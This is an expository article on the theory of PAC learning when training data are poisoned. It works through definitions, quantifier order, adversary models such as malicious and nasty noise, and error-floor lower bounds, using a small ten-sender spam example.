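# The definition of PAC learning under poisoning attacks

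## PAC learning and the poisoning of training data

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples. A learning algorithm receives randomly drawn data and outputs a rule. It succeeds if, with high probability over the random draw, the rule is approximately correct on new data from the same source. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the model in 1984, and much of the theory of what algorithms can and cannot learn builds on it. The original model assumes that every training example is an uncorrupted, independent draw. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call this assumption strong and arguably unrealistic. Data poisoning deliberately violates it. Someone who controls part of the training data, such as a spammer whose messages end up in a spam filter's training set, chooses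 that part so that the algorithm learns the wrong thing. Research on PAC learning under poisoning tries to establish which guarantees still hold, and against which attackers.

### A small example

Let the *instances* be the numbers 1 to k, with k = 10 in numerical examples. Each instance has a fixed true *label*, 0 or 1, which the learner does not know in advance. For example, the instances could be ten email senders, with labels showing whether each is a spammer. A *hypothesis* is a function that gives every instance a label, and the *hypothesis class* H is the set of hypotheses from which the learner may choose. Here H contains all 2ᵏ possible hypotheses, or 1,024 when k = 10.

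The data come from a *distribution* D over labeled examples, which are pairs (x, y) of an instance and a label. In the example, D picks an instance according to some set of weights and attaches its true label. Many texts keep these two parts separate. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) combines them in D, so that a guarantee for every D in a family can cover every labeling as well as every set of weights. A *sample* S of size n consists of n independent draws from D, repeats included. The learner L is an algorithm, possibly randomized, that turns S into a hypothesis h.

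A *loss* function puts a number on a single prediction. For classification the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 when the predicted label is right and 1 when it is wrong. The *risk* of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a fresh example:

Risk_D(h) = E[ Loss(h(x), y) ], where (x, y) ← D.

With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of a mistake. A hypothesis that mislabels three of the ten instances has risk 0.3 if D is uniform, and risk 0.003 if D gives each of those three a probability of 0.001. The learner is not given D, so it cannot compute the risk of a hypothesis and can only count mistakes on the sample.

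### The clean definition

In words, a learner is a PAC learner if, whatever the distribution, it outputs a hypothesis of low risk on all but a small fraction of samples. Mahloujifar and colleagues write this with two functions of the sample size. L is an (ε, δ)-PAC learner for a family 𝒟 of distributions if, for every n and every D in 𝒟,

Pr[ Risk_D(h) ≤ ε(n) ] ≥ 1 − δ(n), where S ← Dⁿ and h ← L(S).

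The probability is over the draw of the sample and the learner's coin flips. A problem is PAC learnable if some learner achieves this with ε(n) and δ(n) that both shrink at least as fast as one over a polynomial in n, and efficiently PAC learnable if that learner also runs in polynomial time. Other definitions fix ε and δ first, and the sample complexity is then the smallest number of examples that suffices.

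Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, used a slightly different setup. His learner received only positive examples, but it could also query an oracle on instances it chose. It had to run in polynomial time, and its hypothesis could not output 1 where the true value was 0. The error and the probability of failure each had to be at most 1/h, where h was a single parameter. Valiant said that two independent parameters would be more precise, and later definitions use two. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, call ε the accuracy parameter and δ the confidence parameter.

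### Why there are two tolerances

Suppose the learner memorizes every label in the sample and guesses 0 for any instance that did not turn up. It can go wrong only on unseen instances whose true label is 1. The worst case is therefore the one in which all ten labels are 1, and there the risk equals the total weight of the unseen instances. Under the uniform distribution a particular instance escapes all n draws with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is also the expected risk. Inclusion-exclusion over the missing instances gives the rest:

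| Sample size n | Expected risk | Chance that risk exceeds 0 | Chance that risk exceeds 0.1 | Chance that risk exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.9996 | 0.983 | 0.847 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.785 | 0.349 | 0.074 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.371 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.142 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |

Each of the last three columns gives δ for one value of ε. With 40 examples, for instance, the learner achieves ε = 0.1 with δ = 0.006. It needs 27 examples to achieve ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

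No sample size brings δ to zero. All n draws may land on the same instance, which happens with probability 10 × 10⁻ⁿ, and the sample then gives the learner only one of the ten labels. This probability is only one in 10¹⁹ for n = 20, but it is positive for every n, so a definition that required δ = 0 would make learning impossible.

The need for ε is harder to see from the table, because under the uniform distribution the chance of any error also falls toward zero as n grows. But if the learner must handle every distribution, then for each n there is one that gives instance 10 a weight of only 1/n, and n draws miss that instance with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 0.37 for large n. A learner that had to be exactly right would therefore keep failing on a good share of samples no matter how many examples it received. Yet an error on an instance of weight 1/n adds at most 1/n to the risk. Kearns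 and Li make the same point in general terms. They note that the error is measured under the same distribution that produces the training data, so mistakes on instances that the training data are very unlikely to contain add little to the error.

Valiant illustrated this with an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. Whatever the proportions, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to give a probability above 1 − 1/h that the types drawn account for all but a 1/h fraction of the marbles. For ten types and h = 10, the bound is 246 draws, compared with 27 when the types are equally common. The bound is higher partly because the proof is loose and partly because it must hold for every distribution.

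A single number, the average risk, can replace the two tolerances ε and δ. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that, for losses between 0 and 1, an (ε, δ) guarantee keeps the average risk at or below ε + δ, and a learner with average risk γ is a (√γ, √γ)-PAC learner. The conversion loses precision but does not affect whether a problem counts as learnable. At n = 40, for example, an average risk of 0.015 yields only ε = δ = 0.12, a much weaker guarantee than those in the table.

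### Realizability, VC dimension and empirical risk minimization

A problem is *realizable* if for every D in the family some hypothesis in H has zero risk. The ten-instance problem is realizable because each instance has one fixed label and H contains every labeling. It would not be realizable if instance 7 had label 1 in 70 percent of its appearances and label 0 in the rest, because even the best hypothesis would be wrong on 30 percent of those appearances. It would also not be realizable if H were too small to contain the true labeling. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses a stricter definition, in which H must contain every labeling rule that could be the true one. The definition above is looser because the zero-risk hypothesis can depend on D, so it may differ from the true rule on instances that D never produces.

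The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich a hypothesis class is. A class shatters a set of instances if it can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class of all labelings of ten instances has d = 10. The class of threshold rules, which give label 1 to every number from some cutoff upward, has d = 1, because these rules can label any single number either way but can never give 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that a class of binary hypotheses is learnable over all distributions if and only if its VC dimension is finite (apart from trivial classes and a mild measure-theoretic condition).

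One half of their proof uses a situation much like the ten instances. The distribution is uniform on d shattered points, and the learner sees m examples. Whatever label it picks for an unseen point is wrong under exactly half of the labelings that fit the sample. Its risk averaged over all labelings is therefore at least (d − m)/(2d), so its risk is at least that high for some labeling. Taking d = 2m gives 1/4. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a set exists for every m, so the bound of 1/4 holds however many examples the learner sees.

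*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is the rule of choosing a hypothesis in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. On clean data from a realizable problem, the minimum is zero, and Blumer and colleagues showed that any learner whose hypothesis in H fits the sample perfectly meets the PAC requirement, given enough data. A hypothesis with risk above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If H is finite, summing over its hypotheses shows that the probability that at least one with risk above ε fits the whole sample is at most |H| e^(−εm). This is at most δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε, or 93 examples for the 1,024 labelings with ε = δ = 0.1. The general bound in terms of d is much looser here, at 5,618 examples, but it also covers infinite classes.

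### What poisoning changes

In a poisoning attack, an adversary alters the training data before the learner receives it. D still generates a clean sample S, but the learner receives an altered version, Ŝ, whose examples are no longer independent draws from D. The argument just given fails at the step that multiplies m probabilities together, because the adversary may choose one example based on the others and may make a bad hypothesis agree with that example.

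An adversary can do damage with or without false labels, as two attacks on the ten instances show. In the first, the adversary flips the label on every appearance of instance 7, which makes up about a tenth of the sample under the uniform distribution. ERM then finds a hypothesis with no mistakes on Ŝ and a true risk of at least 0.1. The attack can't be detected from the data, because an unpoisoned source with the opposite label for instance 7 would have produced the same sample. In the second, the adversary replaces every appearance of instance 7 with a copy of some other example. Every label in Ŝ is correct, but the learner has to guess the label of instance 7. Mahloujifar and colleagues mention this kind of repetition as a way to reduce the effective sample size without false labels.

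Diochnos stresses that the risk of the learned hypothesis is still measured on honest examples, even though the training examples come from the corrupted source. The definition of PAC learning under poisoning keeps Risk_D because the victim of the label-flipping attack would look perfect if it were scored on the corrupted data.

The word "poisoning" has a wider and a narrower use. In his 2026 survey, Diochnos uses it only for attacks in which an adversary with a budget chooses which examples to corrupt. When the examples the adversary may corrupt are selected at random, he calls it noise. In the 2017 paper, he and his coauthors counted both as poisoning, and only the wider use fits their definition.

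Attacks on test inputs are distinct from poisoning. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call attacks on training data *causative* and attacks that leave training alone *exploratory*. Exploratory attacks include evasion attacks, also known as adversarial examples. In their example, a spammer wants to get the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" past a filter that looks only at which words occur. In a causative attack, the spammer first sends a harmless message made of the same words, so that the filter learns to let them through. In an exploratory attack, the spammer disguises the spam itself. A PAC guarantee offers little protection against exploratory attacks, even when the training data is clean. A hypothesis that is wrong only on an instance of weight 0.001 has a risk of 0.001, but an attacker can succeed every time by submitting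 that instance.

The theory of corrupted training data is nearly as old as PAC learning. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, allowed each example, with some fixed probability, to contain any kind of error, which could be chosen by an adversary with unlimited computing power. He suspected that learning was "only feasible with very low error rates", and Kearns and Li, who were motivated by faulty teachers and unreliable communication equipment, proved limits that support this. In 2002 Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz strengthened the adversary by letting it see the whole sample before corrupting it. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes all three as classic work on data poisoning, but notes that their adversaries aim only to raise the overall error rate, not to cause an error on a particular test point. Security researchers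 came to the subject through work on spam filters and intrusion detection. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out the first version of the causative/exploratory taxonomy, and Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that controlling 1 percent of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes filter useless. Much of the work that followed concerned attacks on particular algorithms, as in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). In 2017 Mahloujifar and colleagues brought the two literatures together with a definition of PAC learning in which the class of attackers is a variable.

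## The definition, one quantifier at a time

Mahloujifar and colleagues start from a learning problem, which consists of the instances, the labels, a family 𝒟 of distributions over labeled examples, a hypothesis class H and a loss function. To this they add an *adversary class* 𝒜, the set of attacks that the learner must withstand. For each D in 𝒟 it has a part 𝒜_D, which holds the attacks allowed when the clean data come from D. An attack A is an algorithm, possibly randomized, that turns the clean sample S into the corrupted sample Ŝ. Their Definition 4 calls L an (ε, δ)-PAC learner under the poisoning attacks of 𝒜 if, for every D in 𝒟, every n and every A in 𝒜_D,

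Pr[ Risk_D(h) ≤ ε(n) ] ≥ 1 − δ(n), where S ← Dⁿ, Ŝ ← A(S) and h ← L(Ŝ).

PAC learnability and efficient PAC learnability under 𝒜 then have the same meaning as in the clean case, with ε(n) and δ(n) both at most 1/poly(n). (The other half of Definition 4 deals with adversaries that know the test example.)

This definition adds the words "every A in 𝒜_D" and the step Ŝ ← A(S) to the clean definition. If each 𝒜_D contains only the attack that returns S unchanged, the two definitions coincide. Only the choice of 𝒜 limits what A may do to the sample. A may otherwise replace, add or delete examples, so Ŝ need not have n examples.

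### Who chooses what, and when

L is chosen before D, n and A, so a single L must work for every choice of them. The designer of L knows the problem and the adversary class, and so may know, for example, that at most 5 percent of the sample will be corrupt. The designer does not know which D generates the data or which attack will be used. In Definition 4 the corruption rate is part of 𝒜, so each rate may have its own learner. Diochnos's definition for noisy labels instead requires a single algorithm to handle every noise rate below 1/2. The algorithm receives an upper bound η_b on the rate as an input, and the number of examples it uses may grow polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η_b) as η_b approaches 1/2.

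The distribution comes next, along with the true labels, and the attack comes last. Since the inequality must hold for every attack in 𝒜_D, it must hold for the worst one for this particular L, D and n, and that attack may have the learner's program and a complete table of D built into it. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows what such tailoring can do to any deterministic learner whose chance of exceeding error ε on m clean examples is at least one over a polynomial in m. For each such learner, some attack raises that chance to nearly 1 by replacing only about √m of the examples (up to logarithmic factors) with other, correctly labeled ones. For a million examples, √m is 0.1 percent of the sample. The result does not cover learners whose failure probability is already exponentially small.

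The probability in the formula is over the draw of the sample, the adversary's coin flips and the learner's coin flips. It is not over the test example, because Risk_D already averages over it.

The adversary gains nothing by randomizing its attack. For fixed L, D and n, the failure probability under a randomized attack is an average over the outcomes of the adversary's coin tosses, so at least one outcome gives a failure probability at least as high as the average. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this in a proof to treat the attack as deterministic. The argument applies only to coins that the adversary chooses to toss. Under malicious noise, a coin with probability η decides whether the adversary controls each example. Fixing all those coins at "yes" would give the adversary control of the whole sample, and the attack would no longer belong to the class of malicious-noise attacks.

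The learner's random coins matter because A is chosen after L. An attack can be tailored to the one hypothesis that a deterministic learner outputs on each sample, but if the learner is randomized, the attack has to be tailored to a distribution over hypotheses.

### Why the order matters

Let c be one labeling of the same ten email senders and ¬c the opposite labeling, and suppose we know that one of the two is true. H contains just these two labelings, and D picks senders uniformly. The adversary class also has two members, one that does nothing and one that flips every label.

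| True labeling | Adversary | Labels in the training data | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | does nothing | follow c | c |
| c | flips every label | follow ¬c | c |
| ¬c | does nothing | follow ¬c | ¬c |
| ¬c | flips every label | follow c | ¬c |

For each adversary, some learner reaches zero risk with certainty from a single example. The learner outputs the labeling that agrees with the example if the adversary does nothing, and the labeling that disagrees with it if the adversary flips the label.

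No learner L can succeed more than half the time in both of the following situations. In the first, c is true and the data are clean. In the second, ¬c is true and the adversary has flipped every label. The labels follow c in both, so the samples have the same distribution and L outputs any given hypothesis with the same probability. But a hypothesis with risk r in one situation has risk 1 − r in the other, so for ε below 1/2 it cannot have risk at most ε in both. The two success probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2. A learner that ignores the data and tosses a fair coin between c and ¬c succeeds half the time in each situation, and a larger sample does not make a better guarantee possible.

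Here, each adversary therefore has a learner that succeeds against it with ε = δ = 0, but no single learner succeeds against every adversary for any δ below 1/2. The difficulty also depends on requiring L to succeed for every D. If c were known to be true, L could output it without looking at the data.

The idea behind flipping every label also works at much lower corruption rates. Diochnos describes this idea, the *method of induced distributions*, as a popular technique for impossibility proofs. The adversary makes two competing targets produce the same training distribution, which takes few corruptions if D gives little weight to the instances on which the targets differ.

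A small change to the example makes it learnable. Suppose both candidate labelings mark sender 1 as legitimate, with a 0, and differ only on the other nine senders. If sender 1 then appears in the sample with a 1, the learner can tell that the adversary flipped the labels and can flip them all back. This single learner succeeds against both adversaries unless sender 1 never appears, which has probability 0.9ⁿ, or 0.015 for n = 40. However, this relies on the uniform weights. If 𝒟 also contains distributions that never produce sender 1, the original argument applies to those, and the problem is unlearnable again.

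Quantifier order also explains the difference between the two definitions of realizability in the previous section. If the zero-risk hypothesis must be chosen before D, it has to agree with the true labeling on every instance. As Diochnos shows, if it disagreed at some instance x, it would have nonzero risk under the distribution that always produces x.

### Error and confidence as functions of the sample size

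The functions ε(n) and δ(n) are fixed before D and A, so they cannot depend on either. This rules out some learners that eventually succeed on every distribution. For example, let the instances be all the natural numbers and H all possible labelings of them, and consider the learner that memorizes the sample and guesses 0 elsewhere. For any fixed D, the total weight of the unseen numbers tends to zero as n grows, and so does the learner's average risk. But for any n, D could also be uniform over 2n numbers. The sample then leaves at least half of them unseen, and by the argument of Blumer and colleagues, some labeling gives the learner an average risk of at least 1/4. Therefore no ε(n) and δ(n) that both tend to zero hold for every distribution.

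Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, point out that PAC lower bounds typically exploit this freedom to pick a new hard distribution for each sample size. In practice, the distribution usually stays the same as data accumulate. For attacks in which the adversary knows the test example, they use a finite set of distributions such that, for every learner and every sample size n, at least one distribution in the set is hard. By the pigeonhole principle, for each learner, some distribution in the set must be hard for infinitely many n.

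By "at most 1/poly(n)" Mahloujifar and colleagues mean at most n^(−a) for some constant a > 0, up to constant factors. On clean data the ten-sender problem meets this easily. The bound from the previous section says that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples suffice for ERM. Setting δ(n) = 1/n and solving for ε gives

ε(n) = (ln 1024 + ln n)/n,

which is 0.115 for n = 100 and 0.014 for n = 1,000. Below n = 10 the formula gives a value above 1, so the guarantee is empty there. The requirement that it hold for every n therefore costs nothing at small sample sizes.

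*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) requires only that the two functions tend to zero. A learner with ε(n) = 1/ln n would meet this weaker condition but not the polynomial requirement. It would need about 22,000 examples to bring the error down to 0.1 and about 485 million to bring it down to 0.05.

The translation to the textbook form, with a sample size m(ε, δ) that suffices for given tolerances, is mechanical in both directions. If ε(n) and δ(n) are at most n^(−a), then a sample of size (1/min(ε, δ))^(1/a) is enough for tolerances ε and δ, and this is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Conversely, suppose that m(ε, δ) = K/(εδ)ᵏ examples suffice for some constants K and k. A learner with n examples can then aim for

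ε = δ = (K/n)^(1/(2k)),

which is again at most 1/poly(n). With K = 10 and k = 1, for instance, 1,000 examples give ε = δ = 0.1.

A textbook learner usually receives ε and δ as inputs, whereas L in Definition 4 receives only Ŝ and has to infer its target accuracy from the length of Ŝ. If the adversary can add or delete examples, that length is no longer n. This is harmless if the adversary can change the length by at most a constant factor.

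A more serious difference is that under poisoning, ε(n) may be unable to reach zero. If the adversary can either carry out the label-flipping attack on instance 7 from the previous section or leave the data alone, and instance 7 has weight 0.1, then ε(n) cannot fall below 0.1 while δ(n) stays below 1/2, however large n is. This risk of 0.1 is an *error floor*. A problem with an error floor is not PAC learnable under 𝒜 in the strict sense, but a learner can still be an (ε, δ)-PAC learner with a constant ε at or above the floor. Many results about poisoning take this form.

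### From two tolerances to one average

The conversion between (ε, δ) and average error, which the previous section stated for clean data, carries over to poisoned data without change. Fix D, n and A, and let R be the risk of the hypothesis that L outputs. R is a random number between 0 and 1, provided that the loss is. If R is at most ε except with probability δ, then

E[R] ≤ ε + δ,

because the good outcomes contribute at most ε to the average and the bad ones at most δ. In the other direction, Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative random number with average γ exceeds t with probability at most γ/t. Taking t = √γ makes L a (√γ, √γ)-PAC learner. Other values of t trade one tolerance against the other. An average risk of 0.01, for example, gives ε = δ = 0.1, but also ε = 0.2 with δ = 0.05. The average alone cannot give more than this, since a learner whose risk is just above 0.1 on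 just under a tenth of all samples, and zero on the rest, also has an average risk of about 0.01.

Both steps hold for each combination of D, n and A, so they still hold with "for every" in front of them. If the worst average error is at most n^(−a), then its square root is at most n^(−a/2), which is also polynomially small. So a problem is PAC learnable under 𝒜 exactly when some learner has a worst average error of at most 1/poly(n).

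The loss of precision matters more when there is an error floor. If the average risk stays at 0.01 no matter how much data the learner has, Markov's inequality gives ε = δ = 0.1. On clean data, a standard way to do better is to split the sample into k + 1 parts, train a hypothesis on each of k parts, and use the remaining part to pick a good one. The probability that all k hypotheses are bad shrinks exponentially in k, because the parts are independent.

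An adversary that sees the whole sample can destroy that independence, because its changes to one part may depend on all the others. Blanc and colleagues showed that the standard method can fail under nasty noise, where the adversary sees the clean sample and picks which examples to corrupt. They also gave a method that turns a learner with average error γ on n examples into one whose error is at most γ plus a small extra term, except with probability δ. The number of examples grows by a factor of log(1/δ) times a polynomial in one over the extra term. For γ = 0.01, the error is only slightly above 0.01 at any confidence level, whereas Markov's inequality gives a bound of 0.1 at 90 percent confidence.

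### The worst case outside or inside the average

In Definition 4 the adversary is chosen before the sample is drawn. Written with average error, the quantity that the learner has to keep small is

sup over A in 𝒜_D of E_S[ Risk_D(L(A(S))) ],

where sup (supremum) stands for the worst case and the risk is also averaged over any coins. Blanc and colleagues define learning with expected error the other way round:

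E_S[ sup over permitted Ŝ of Risk_D(L(Ŝ)) ].

Here the worst corruption is chosen separately for each sample.

The second quantity is at least as large as the first if every attack in 𝒜_D turns S into a permitted Ŝ. The two are equal if 𝒜_D contains every way of assigning a permitted Ŝ to each S, because 𝒜_D then includes the attack that picks the corruption that raises the risk most for each S. This attack achieves the worst case on every sample, or comes arbitrarily close if no corruption attains it. The same reasoning applies to the probability of failure, with an attack that picks the corruption most likely to push the risk above ε.

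They differ when the adversary cannot follow that rule. Suppose the adversary may delete all appearances of one sender from the training data. All ten true labels are 1, the learner memorizes the sample and guesses 0 for the rest, and n = 10. Without an attack, the average risk is 0.349. An adversary that must name its sender in advance raises this to only 0.414, because that sender may already be missing from the sample. An adversary that sees the sample first always deletes a sender that appears in it, which adds 0.1 to the risk every time and brings the average to 0.449.

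Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, build the distinction into their definitions. (This is Gregory Valiant, not Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning.) Their adaptive adversary corrupts the sample after seeing it, and its success is an expectation of a supremum over corrupted samples. Their oblivious adversary must replace D with a nearby distribution D′ before any data are drawn, so the supremum is outside the expectation. The malicious noise adversary is between the two, because it knows the examples drawn so far but not the later ones. Limiting the adversary's running time can also separate the two quantities, since finding the worst corruption may take too long.

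In the definition of nasty noise that Blanc and colleagues use, the number of corrupted examples must follow a binomial distribution but may depend on the clean sample. An adversary can therefore corrupt few examples in samples on which the learner fails anyway and more in samples where the extra corruption helps. Whether a particular Ŝ is permitted then depends on what the adversary does to other samples, so a supremum taken separately for each sample S is not determined by S alone. A fixed cap, such as at most ηn corrupted examples in every sample, removes this dependence, and the two quantities agree again.

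### Whether the adversary knows the learner's coins

In Definition 4 the adversary receives only S, and L tosses its coins when it runs on Ŝ. The adversary may know the learner's program, but not the results of its coin tosses. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the malicious noise model is technically harsher on this point, because its adversary knows the learner's full state, including its randomness. The two models do not differ on this point when the learner is deterministic.

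Chornomaz and colleagues call the two cases *private* and *public* randomness. With r for the learner's coins and L_r for the learner that uses them, the worst-case average errors are

private: E_S[ sup over Ŝ of E_r[ Risk_D(L_r(Ŝ)) ] ]

public: E_S,r[ sup over Ŝ of Risk_D(L_r(Ŝ)) ].

(Their own formulas use the error on a known test example in place of the risk.) The public version is at least as large, because the adversary can choose a different corruption for each r.

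The difference can be large. Gao and colleagues analyze a learner that trains only on a small random part of the sample. If the adversary can replace b of n examples and the learner picks k = √(n/b), the chosen part contains a corrupted example with probability at most kb/n = √(b/n). With a million examples and b = 100, the learner trains on 100 examples, all of them clean with probability at least 0.99. For the ten senders, ERM on 100 clean examples has a risk above 0.1 with probability below 0.05 under any D, so the total probability of failure is below 0.06. An adversary that knows the coins knows which 100 examples the learner will use and can replace all of them.

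Gao and colleagues proved that learning remains possible against an adversary that knows the coins if the number of corrupted examples grows more slowly than the sample size. Their learner for this case takes a majority vote among hypotheses trained on different parts of the data. This vote may lie outside H, whereas the subsampling learner's output stays inside H if its training method does. They proved both results for adversaries that know the test example, so the results also hold for those that do not.

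A learner with public coins can do better than a deterministic one, even though L_r is a deterministic algorithm once r is known. Chornomaz and colleagues explain that the adversary sees r before it corrupts the data, but D is fixed before r is drawn, so D cannot depend on the coins. They proved that, for adversaries that know the test example, any average error achievable with private coins is also achievable with public ones.

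Their proof constructs a new learner that uses the same random number r, between 0 and 1, whatever sample it receives. The new learner predicts 1 on an instance x if r is at most the original learner's probability of predicting 1 on x, and predicts 0 otherwise. Suppose the true label is 1 and the adversary can push the original learner's probability of predicting 1 down to 0.7, but no lower. The new learner then errs only if r is above 0.7. The same corrupted sample is the worst one for every value of r, so knowing r does not help the adversary.

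This result does not answer the question for Definition 4, where the adversary must choose the same corruption for all test examples because it does not know which one will be drawn. The worst sample may then differ between instances, and which instances matter may depend on r. The construction still guarantees that the average risk with public coins is no higher than the original learner's average error against an adversary that knows the test example but not the coins. That error can be higher than the average risk in Definition 4.

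### A family with only one distribution

Mahloujifar and colleagues write that their clean definition covers distribution-specific learning if 𝒟 contains a single distribution. Taken literally, this makes the problem trivial, because D determines the true labels as well as the weights. If the problem is realizable, the designer of L can find a hypothesis with zero risk on that one distribution in advance and have L always output it. Such a learner has ε = δ = 0 without reading any data, and no poisoning attack can affect it.

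The useful version fixes only the *instance marginal*, which is the distribution of the instances without their labels. The family 𝒟 then contains one distribution for each possible labeling, which gives 1,024 distributions for the ten senders with uniform weights. Mahloujifar and colleagues use such a family in one of their proofs, with uniform instances and arbitrary labels, and Gao and colleagues and Blanc and colleagues define fixed-distribution learning this way. In distribution-free learning, 𝒟 contains every combination of weights and labeling.

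Diochnos distinguishes two further meanings of "distribution-specific". In one, the learner receives the instance distribution as a hint and can adapt to it. In the other, a single learner must work for a limited range of distributions without a hint. Definition 4 can express both. The designer can build the instance marginal into L when 𝒟 has only one, but the same L must handle all of them when 𝒟 has several.

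Knowing the marginal can help a learner detect an attack without helping it undo one. If the senders are known to be equally common and sender 7 is missing from a sample of 100, the learner can be almost certain that someone removed it, because this would happen by chance only about 3 times in 100,000. But the learner still has to guess whether sender 7 is a spammer.

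## Adversaries limited only by how many examples they corrupt

Definition 4 becomes a concrete requirement only once we fix the adversary class 𝒜. The oldest choice limits only how many examples the adversary may corrupt. Kearns and Li defend it by analogy with the distribution D. A strength of PAC learning is that it assumes nothing about D, and they see little sense in keeping that generality for the clean data while assuming that the errors take a convenient form. Errors may be rare, but a hardware failure can corrupt an example in ways nobody predicted.

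The argument is even stronger for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who learns that a guarantee covers only flipped labels can corrupt the data in another way. A learner that meets Definition 4 for one adversary class also meets it for every class contained in it, because the learner has to succeed against every attack in the larger class. One theorem about arbitrary corruptions therefore covers flipped labels, repeated examples, transmission faults and attacks nobody has invented yet. The designer has to estimate only the corruption rate η, and may be able to do so from knowing who supplies the data.

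In Definition 4's notation, 𝒜_D is then the same set for every D, although an attack in it may still be tailored to one D. The two standard versions of this class are malicious noise and nasty noise.

### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. The learner's sample comes about one example at a time, and each example takes three steps:

1. A coin lands heads with probability η.
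2. On tails, the learner receives a fresh clean draw from D.
3. On heads, the adversary supplies any pair (x′, y′) it likes.

The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows D, the true labeling, and everything that has happened so far, but it cannot foresee later coin tosses or later clean examples. Kearns and Li adopted this restriction only for convenience. They say that their results also hold if the adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the sample in any manner, as when failing equipment produces a burst of errors.

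Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, made a model of this kind their starting point. Here the whole clean sample exists before the attack begins:

1. D generates a clean sample S of n examples.
2. The adversary looks at S and chooses which examples to corrupt.
3. It replaces those examples with anything it likes.

The adversary of Bshouty and colleagues also knows the true labeling, the distribution and the learning algorithm. The number of examples it corrupts in a sample of size n follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and η, the noise rate, as in the malicious noise model. For large n, this is close to a fixed cap of ηn.

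A nasty adversary can imitate a malicious one by tossing the coins itself and corrupting only the positions where they land heads, so nasty noise is at least as hard to withstand. In the example of the ten email senders, suppose D is uniform and η = 0.1. The number of examples from sender 7 then has exactly the binomial distribution that the definition prescribes, so a nasty adversary may corrupt all of those examples and remove sender 7 from every sample. A malicious adversary can't do this. In a sample of 100, about nine honest examples from sender 7 remain on average, and the adversary can only try to outnumber them with false ones.

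### Two targets and one poisoned sample

Kearns and Li proved their limits with the method of induced distributions, which the previous section met in the case where an adversary flips every label. In terms of Definition 4, the general statement is a short lemma. Let D₀ and D₁ be two distributions in 𝒟 with different true labelings. Suppose that 𝒜 allows an attack A₀ on D₀ and an attack A₁ on D₁ such that the poisoned sample has the same distribution in both cases:

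A₀(S) for S ← D₀ⁿ is distributed like A₁(S) for S ← D₁ⁿ.

If no hypothesis has risk at most ε under both D₀ and D₁, then every learner's risk exceeds ε with probability at least 1/2 under one of them.

The argument about flipped labels applies here unchanged. L cannot distinguish D₀ from D₁, and no hypothesis succeeds under both, so L's success probabilities under D₀ and D₁ add up to at most 1.

A version for average risk needs no ε. If, for every hypothesis, the risks under D₀ and D₁ add up to at least m, then the learner's average risk is at least m/2 under one of the two distributions. Both versions hold regardless of the learner's running time. If the condition holds for every n, more data cannot help.

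The method also works with more than two targets, and Kearns and Li used this against learners that see only positive examples. Take t special instances and t labelings, each of which labels a different one of these instances negative and the rest positive. The clean positive examples never include the negative instance, so the adversary supplies it, falsely labeled as positive, just enough times to make it as frequent as each of the others. The learner then cannot tell which of the t instances is negative. For conjunctions of k Boolean variables (rules such as "x₁ and not x₃"), a learner with δ below 1/k can therefore tolerate only a corruption rate below ε/(k − 1). With 11 variables and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1 percent.

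### The two floors

To get the error floor for malicious noise, take two labelings that agree on sender 1, marking it as legitimate, and differ on sender 7. Let D produce only these two senders, and give sender 7 a weight of m. Whenever the adversary controls an example, it supplies sender 7 with the false label. The learner then receives sender 7 with the true label at rate (1 − η)m and with the false label at rate η. The two rates are equal when

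m = η/(1 − η).

At this weight the poisoned sample looks the same whichever labeling is true. A deterministic hypothesis must give sender 7 a single label, which is wrong under one of the two labelings and gives a risk there of η/(1 − η). By the lemma, no learner that outputs deterministic hypotheses can have both ε below this value and δ below 1/2. For η = 0.1 the value is 1/9, or about 0.111.

Kearns and Li instead bound the rate η, showing that a learner with error below ε can tolerate only rates below ε/(1 + ε). They worked with separate sources of positive and negative examples, whereas the single-source version above follows Diochnos. That version applies to any class in which two hypotheses agree on one instance and differ on another. An adversary with a higher rate than it needs can use the surplus to supply honest examples, so a larger η never helps the learner.

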